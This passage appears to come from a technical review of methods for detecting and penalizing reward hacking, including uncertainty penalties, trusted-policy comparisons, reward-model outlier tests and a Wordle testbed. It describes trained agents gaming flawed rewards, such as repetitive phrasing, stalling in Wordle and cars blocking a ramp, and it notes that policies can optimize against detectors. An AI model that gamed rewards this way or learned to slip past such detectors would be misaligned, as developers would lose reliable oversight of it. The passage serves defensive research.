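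Independent measures are also hard to find. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there is no exact answer to show which model is right.

### Getting some of the information back

Disagreement can still be useful despite these results. The proposition rules out recovering the shared error from scores alone, and its conditions are weaker when the models have different pre-training or when trusted outside information is available. Different pre-training makes some shared errors private to individual models, so disagreement can reveal them. The gain from 87.3% to 90.0% in the Reddit experiment is evidence for this. But the lists and long summaries persisted, probably because the models still learned from the same preference data and similar text.

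Even a sparse trusted signal can help a lot. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run with a single evaluator and added the correct answer to its prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the problems had this check and declined only slightly when 1% did. The solution-writing model did not see which problems were checked, so a template that worked only on a misinformed evaluator could fail on any of them. The check required problems with known answers.

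For Bayesian REX, the outside information is a label from somebody who has watched the suspect policy, and it can help even if a feature is missing. In the version of the two-feature game without points, suppose someone labels the idle policy worse than all three demonstrations. The demonstrations require a positive weight on time, and the new label requires a negative one. No reward fits all the labels, which shows that the features are inadequate, although not which feature is missing. Real preferences contain some mistakes, so a few misranked pairs would be weak evidence, but a persistent failure to rank clearly different episodes would be a reason to retrain the network. In Seaquest, by contrast, one labelled segment of idling was enough to make the no-op policy's predicted return negative, so the 64 features did distinguish idling from play and only the weights needed correcting.

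## Uncertainty penalties and detectors tested on known exploits

Researchers who train language models often subtract reward uncertainty from an answer's score and check whether the resulting answers are better, without trying to identify exploits. Other researchers test whether a detector can find policies or answers already known to be exploits. Only this second kind of test can measure how many exploits a detector catches and how many good policies it flags by mistake.

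### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

A typical penalty replaces a reward model's score r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x, with

r(x, y) − k × u(x, y).

Here u is the estimated uncertainty, usually the standard deviation or variance of the reward, and k is a constant that someone has to choose. If the reward is normally distributed, the 0.05-VaR is a penalized score of this form, where u is the standard deviation and k = 1.645.

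Suppose one answer scores 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another scores 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If k is 1, the penalized scores are 2.5 and 2, so the safer answer ranks higher. If k is 0.5, they are 2.75 and 3, so the riskier answer ranks higher. The formula sets how much extra score makes up for extra uncertainty, but it doesn't determine whether the riskier answer is really better.

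A penalty can therefore improve the final answers without being a good detector. Many studies use *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the penalty wrongly rejects the best answer, the runner-up may be almost as good, so the false alarm does little harm. Wrongly rejecting a whole policy does much more harm, as with the Breakout agent that scored 401. Better final answers show that a penalty helped on balance, but they don't show what share of the exploits it caught.

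### A normal distribution around one reward model

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) estimated uncertainty from a single reward model. The paper kept the weights of a pretrained network fixed and trained a small correction to them on pairwise preferences, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. It then applied the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a covariance Σ computed from the curvature of the log posterior there. The more a small change to a weight worsens the fit, the smaller that weight's variance.

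For small changes in the weights, the reward changes almost linearly. If g lists how fast an answer's reward changes with each weight, the variance of that reward is

gᵀΣg.

This has the same form as the variance of an Atari policy's return, ΦᵀΣΦ, with g in place of the feature counts. The correction can include weights deep inside the network, whereas Brown and colleagues sampled only the last layer. But a normal distribution around one solution leaves out very different rewards that fit the preferences equally well.

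To test the penalty, Yang and colleagues needed a true reward that they could compute, so they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the "gold" standard. It labelled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and they trained a much smaller proxy reward model on those labels. They then sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and selected from increasingly large sets of these answers.

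As the number of candidate answers N grew, the proxy's score for the selected answers kept rising, but at large N the gold score began to fall. Subtracting the proxy's uncertainty from its score gave considerably better gold scores, and penalties based on the standard deviation and the variance performed about equally well. Training a language model against a proxy with reinforcement learning produced much worse failures. One answer kept repeating phrases about quality and integrity, and it scored 7.1 on the proxy but −0.9 on the gold model.

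The best-of-N experiment measures final quality, not how well the penalty detects exploits. Its closest evidence about detection is that the penalty grew with N, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that uncertainty rises for unfamiliar answers. But the best of 12,500 answers would be unusual even if it were excellent, so a growing penalty doesn't distinguish exploits from improvements. The gold model is also a learned reward model, so an answer that exploited both models would count as a success.

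### Penalizing what the reward model rarely sees

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured uncertainty without a distribution over rewards. They trained a second network to predict the hidden state at an intermediate layer of a frozen reward model. The language model itself generated the training answers, so the method needed prompts but no preference labels. The prediction error is small for answers like those in training and larger for unusual ones. "Curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning reward an agent for such errors to encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the error from the reward model's score and call this "caution".

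The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems. Answers were scored by whether they were correct, which is a more reliable measure than a gold model's score. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two sets show how well it works on unfamiliar problems. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any N, and the second is the accuracy at N = 512.

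| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Prediction error only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Reward model minus prediction error | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large N. But on the other two sets, it was better to ignore the reward model and pick the answer with the smallest prediction error, which is the most typical answer. On BigBench-Hard, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time, so giving its score any weight was harmful. The gain there may come less from detecting the reward model's errors than from replacing it with a preference for typical answers.

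The prediction target also affected accuracy. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the weight on the prediction error from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (prediction error only). At a weight of 0.8 and N = 512, accuracy was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's hidden state and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network.

They also prove that, for linear rewards and under conditions they call somewhat strong, the advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N). As N grows, the shortfall from the best available answer becomes negligible relative to that answer's reward.

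These results concern accuracy and don't include a detection rate. The prediction error doesn't depend on which answers people compared or preferred. The penalty applies to correct but unusual solutions and misses exploits whose hidden states look ordinary.

### A warning placed on the traps

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, claims a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking. The method divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. An agent chooses the action with the highest value of

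μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the action's average estimated value over an ensemble of five estimators, σ_m is the disagreement among those estimators, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. With Singha's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h.

Division works as intended only if the estimated value is positive. An action with a value of −6 and a total uncertainty of 2 gets a score of −2, so uncertainty raises the score of a bad action. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score assumes a positive value.

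The main test is a 10×10 grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and each step subtracts 0.1. Each of three trap squares gives 4 on every visit, although the true objective penalizes these visits. In the last 100 episodes, a standard deep Q-learning agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, and the agent with the discount visited them 274 times, a 93.6% reduction.

However, the discounted agent did not learn the task reliably. An episode lasts at most 80 steps, so an agent that always reached the goal would earn at least 10 − 8 = 2 per episode, even if it took the longest route and never visited a trap. The reported mean reward is 1.23, so the agent must have missed the goal in some episodes. Singha calls the low reward intentional because the agent avoids the traps, but avoiding traps does not explain missing the goal.

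Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Another table lists 10 trap visits for the discounted agent, not 274, on the same grid over the same number of final episodes. On a 6×6 grid, the agent had an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0. Singha defines the "alignment gap" as the difference between these returns, which is 13.1 here, but reports 3.2. A gap of 13.1 would be an 83% reduction from the ordinary agent's 77.6, not the stated 95.9%.

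The simulated annotators are a bigger problem for detection. According to the appendix, one of them gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else, while the other two are as consistent on traps as elsewhere. Typical disagreement is therefore higher on traps by design, at about 0.6 compared with 0.2 on other squares. The experiment shows that an agent can use a warning, but it doesn't show that annotators or reward models would disagree about a real exploit.

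In an ablation on the small grid without annotators, the discount based only on the ensemble reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, which is fairer evidence for the method. But the ensemble's estimators predict the observed reward, so if an agent visits a trap often, they learn to agree on its observed reward of 4. Their agreement is correct but is not evidence about the intended reward. A reward posterior instead concerns what reward the preferences imply.

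Singha also tested two simulated walking robots. For one of them, Walker2d, the benchmark for proper walking was a return of 110, taken from a policy trained with an extra penalty on jerky joint movements. Ordinary agents' returns spiked to about 350, which Singha interprets as exploits of the simulator, while the discounted agent's stayed near 110. An agent that was too cautious to walk faster would get the same result. Trap visits and returns measure how the agent behaved, not whether the uncertainty was higher for exploits than for real improvements.

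### When averaging over rewards raises the score

Of the two derivations that Hahami and colleagues published in June 2026, the Bayesian one adds uncertainty to the score instead of subtracting it. The reason lies in how language models use rewards. Training that maximizes reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model has a known solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the reward r is uncertain, this derivation averages the multiplier over the posterior. The result is the same as training on an effective reward of

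β log E[exp(r/β)].

The exponential function gets steeper as r increases, so a possible high reward raises the average multiplier more than an equally likely low reward reduces it. Suppose β is 1 and one answer has a certain reward of 2, so its multiplier is e², about 7.4. Another answer has a reward of either 0 or 4, with equal probability. Its average reward is also 2, but its average multiplier is (1 + 54.6)/2, or 27.8, the same as for a certain reward of 3.3. Relative to the reference model, training would favour the uncertain answer nearly four times as strongly as the certain one.

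In their other derivation, with an adversary who can make the rewards worse, the effective reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

which is about 0.7 for the uncertain answer. The same posterior therefore supports a score of 3.3 or 0.7, or 2 if one simply takes the average.

This matters for reward hacking because many exploits, like the uncertain answer, get a very high reward under some plausible reward functions and a low one under others. Averaging the multipliers would steer training towards these exploits. The derivation is correct if the posterior is right and robustness is not a concern, so caution needs another justification, such as the suspicion that the posterior itself is flawed. The adversary is one way to express that suspicion.

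For a normally distributed reward, the cautious derivation also sets k to 1/(2β) when u is the variance. Hahami and colleagues point out that with five reward models, the typical error in an estimated variance is about 71% of its true value. They also note that preference labels record only which answer won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference look the same in the training data, which makes the uncertainty estimates less accurate. Their paper is theoretical and includes no tests of detection or final quality.

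### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a benchmark for detecting reward hacking. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards, with the true reward known, in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. With five of the nine, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left the passengers stuck.

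Since a sudden drop gives little warning, Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could spot bad policies without seeing the true reward. They gave it a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network whose true reward was acceptable but not the best possible. The detector runs the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current state. It summarizes the differences over the run as an average or a range. A policy that often acts differently from the trusted one gets a high score. The detector uses no reward model or posterior.

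The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Setting | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
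| Merging traffic, only part of the road monitored | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic policy, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% in at least one setting, and the ones that do best at the traffic bottleneck are among the worst on epidemic policy. Someone with a new task would not know which detector to use. The samples are also small. The bottleneck has only 27 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the score by almost four points.

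Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F1 score at its best threshold. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of exploits caught. On the traffic-merging task with the wrong reward weights, all three detectors reach 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them are problematic, so this result does not show that the detectors can distinguish problematic policies from acceptable ones.

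The benchmark is easier than real use because of its labels. One of the researchers sorted the policies by their true reward, and the benchmark leaves out any policy whose label was ambiguous. Also, 38 of the 74 policies are problematic, which is probably a far larger share than a developer would find among ordinary candidates.

The epidemic example also shows that comparing a behaviour with the trusted policy can't determine whether it is an exploit. The larger networks tightened social distancing earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues call this problematic because the true reward includes the political cost of restrictions imposed before people see signs of infection. Someone who ignored that cost would call the behaviour an improvement, but its distance from the trusted policy would be the same.

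Pan and colleagues warn that an agent will optimize against a detector that becomes part of its training, so the detector has to be robust to that optimization. The warning also applies to uncertainty penalties, because training on a penalized score favours behaviour with high reward and low estimated uncertainty, whether or not the reward is correct.

### Outliers inside the reward model

The uncertainty measure in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* is an answer's distance from the answers that the language model wrote after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The same paper turns that distance into a detector. Its reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, and training pushes the list to keep what predicts human preferences and drop the rest. The researchers compute the average μ and covariance Σ of these lists over the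 fine-tuned model's answers. For a new answer with list s, they compute the squared distance

(s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ).

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where ordinary answers vary little. If ordinary answers are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so it can be converted into a probability. The detector flags an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be as far from the average. The share of answers flagged at each point in training measures how bad the hacking has become.

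The researchers tested this with four language models on fifteen data sets. They had GPT-4 identify exploits from a list of known patterns, including excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. In their plots, the answers GPT-4 identified are much farther from the average than other answers. The share of flagged answers is low early in reinforcement learning and rises sharply later, when answers from models trained with a standard reward model get worse by GPT-4's judgement.

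This is more direct evidence about detection than any of the penalty studies provide, because it compares the signal for exploits with the signal for ordinary answers from the same trained model. But a plot showing two separate groups does not give a detection rate. GPT-4's list also limits what the test can find, because exploits missing from the list count as ordinary answers, and GPT-4 may share mistakes with the reward model.

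More than 1% of ordinary answers would probably exceed the 1% threshold. Before estimating the covariance, the researchers discard ordinary answers that lie far from the centre, so that the rest look more like a normal distribution. This makes the covariance smaller and the distances larger. They also transform the representations in a way that makes exploits stand out more.

The result depends heavily on the representation. In a standard reward model, the outliers are scattered and don't reliably indicate hacking, so a developer who applied the same test to an off-the-shelf model could get flags that mean very little. Even in the compressed representation, Euclidean distance and the angle between vectors failed to separate the two groups clearly.

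The researchers also use the distance as a penalty during training. GPT-4 compared answers from Llama2-7B models trained with and without it. On prompts about harmful requests, where the compressed reward model still showed some hacking, the penalized version won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3%. On prompts asking for help, where the researchers saw no obvious hacking left, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. The penalty helped more where more hacking remained, but these comparisons again measure final answer quality.

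### Logged games of Wordle

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that includes both certified exploits and real improvements. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, plays Wordle, a game of guessing a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. Only 156 words are allowed, so the author could compute the exact probability of every guess.

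The true objective is to solve the game in few turns. The flawed reward gives too much credit for yellow tiles, so a player can collect reward by delaying the solution. The author accepted this reward only after confirming that a competent player earned 1.72 times as much of it as a random player. A reward for yellow tiles alone failed this check.

Reinforcement learning on flawed rewards failed to produce an exploit in seven attempts. In most versions, stalling earned only 0.03 or 0.04 more reward than solving. In one run with a much larger incentive, the model began to stall and its average game length rose to 6 turns, but the average fell back to 3.75 by the end of training. The author therefore wrote a program that collected yellow tiles and trained the model to imitate it.

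One of these exploits was a false alarm. It passed certification because its true score was 0.051 below the starting model's, but two repetitions of the same recipe gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew it. Detector tests depend on labels like these, so the labels need replication as much as the detector does.

For the detection test, a faithful policy played 2,000 games and chose a word at random 15% of the time. A standard statistical method can estimate how a different policy would score without running it. It gives each logged game a weight w, which is how much more likely the new policy was to make those guesses than the one that made them. If the two policies behave very differently, a few games carry almost all the weight and the estimate becomes useless. The usual measure of this *coverage* for n games is

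(Σw)² / (n Σw²),

which is 1 if all the weights are equal and 1/n if one game has all the weight. The author set the alarm at 0.05, the equivalent of 100 games out of 2,000. The figures for play come from several evaluation runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Policy | Games solved | True score | Flawed reward | Coverage | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the faithful policy | 55.0% | 0.255 | 0.396 | 0.64 | no |
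| Trained on the flawed reward, not an exploit | 58.0% | 0.287 | 0.405 | 0.48 | no |
| Best real improvement | – | – | – | 0.03 | yes |
| Strong exploit | 12.5% | 0.047 | 0.521 | 0.00 | yes |
| Mild exploit | 24.0% | 0.101 | 0.442 | 0.00 | yes |
| Exploit that solves more games | 64.5% | 0.207 | 0.527 | 0.00 | yes |

The alarm caught all three exploits, including the one that was hardest to see. The policy using that exploit solved more games than the faithful policy, which solved 58%, so anyone tracking only the share of solved games would have promoted it. But it took longer to solve them, and its true score was lower. The alarm also fired for the best real improvement, for much the same reason that Bayesian REX flagged the MAP policy in Breakout. Both signals measure distance from familiar behaviour, and the improved policy behaved very differently.

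The author then compared the exploits with a benign policy whose weights varied as much as theirs. None of six diagnostic measures passed a preset test of whether it responded specifically to hacking. A simpler measure, the share of a policy's guesses that the faithful policy would make only through random exploration, looked more promising. It was at most 5% for every benign policy, 12% for a bad policy that was not an exploit, and 15% to 16% for the exploits.

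The author does not call that number a detector, because the experiment did not include two cases in which it could fail. One is an exploit that uses only words the faithful policy also favors, and the other is a good player with very different preferences. The study also used a single random seed. The exploits imitate a program written to play differently, so they may be easier to detect than exploits that develop gradually during training.

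### How many flags are correct

*RH-Detect* (October 2026) uses language models as judges to detect reward hacking. Judges might recognize an exploit that looks statistically ordinary, but related models often make the same mistakes, so several judges could agree that there is no exploit and still be wrong.

For any detector, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common exploits are. Suppose a developer has 100 policies, five of them exploits, and a detector that catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 20% of good policies. The detector would flag four of the exploits and 19 of the 95 good policies, so only 4 of its 23 flags, or 17%, would be correct.

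In general, if a fraction p of the policies are exploits, the detector catches a fraction d of them, and it flags a fraction f of the good ones, the share of flags that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

If 50 of the 100 policies were exploits, 40 of the same detector's 50 flags would be correct. About half the policies in the benchmark of Pan and colleagues are exploits, so a detector tested there can look far more useful than it would be where exploits are rare. For half its flags to be correct with only five exploits, the detector could flag no more than 4 of the 95 good policies, a false-alarm rate of about 4%. None of the tests on known exploits is large enough to measure a rate that low. In Atari, for example, the rule based on the reward posterior caught one of three exploits and wrongly flagged one of five real improvements.

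A detector can save work even when most of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who watches only the flagged policies watches 23 instead of 100 and finds four of the five exploits, missing one among the other 77. If the developer instead discards every flagged policy automatically, they lose 19 good ones, which could include the best if the false alarms fall on policies that behave unusually.

The proportion of exploits also depends on which policies the developer checks. Optimization pushes exploits towards the top of the ranking by predicted return. Suppose all five are among the ten highest-ranked policies. If the detector kept the same error rates there, it would flag four exploits and one good policy. But the good policies near the top are the ones most likely to have found something new, so their false-alarm rate would probably exceed 20%.

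Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. In that case, a second detector with the same error rates, applied to the 23 flagged policies, would on average flag 3.2 of the four exploits and 3.8 of the 19 good policies, so nearly half of the policies flagged twice would be exploits. But posterior spread, distance from a trusted policy, distance inside a reward model and the coverage of logged games all respond to unfamiliar behaviour. A policy that improves by doing something new could trigger all of them, in which case a second flag would add little evidence of an exploit.
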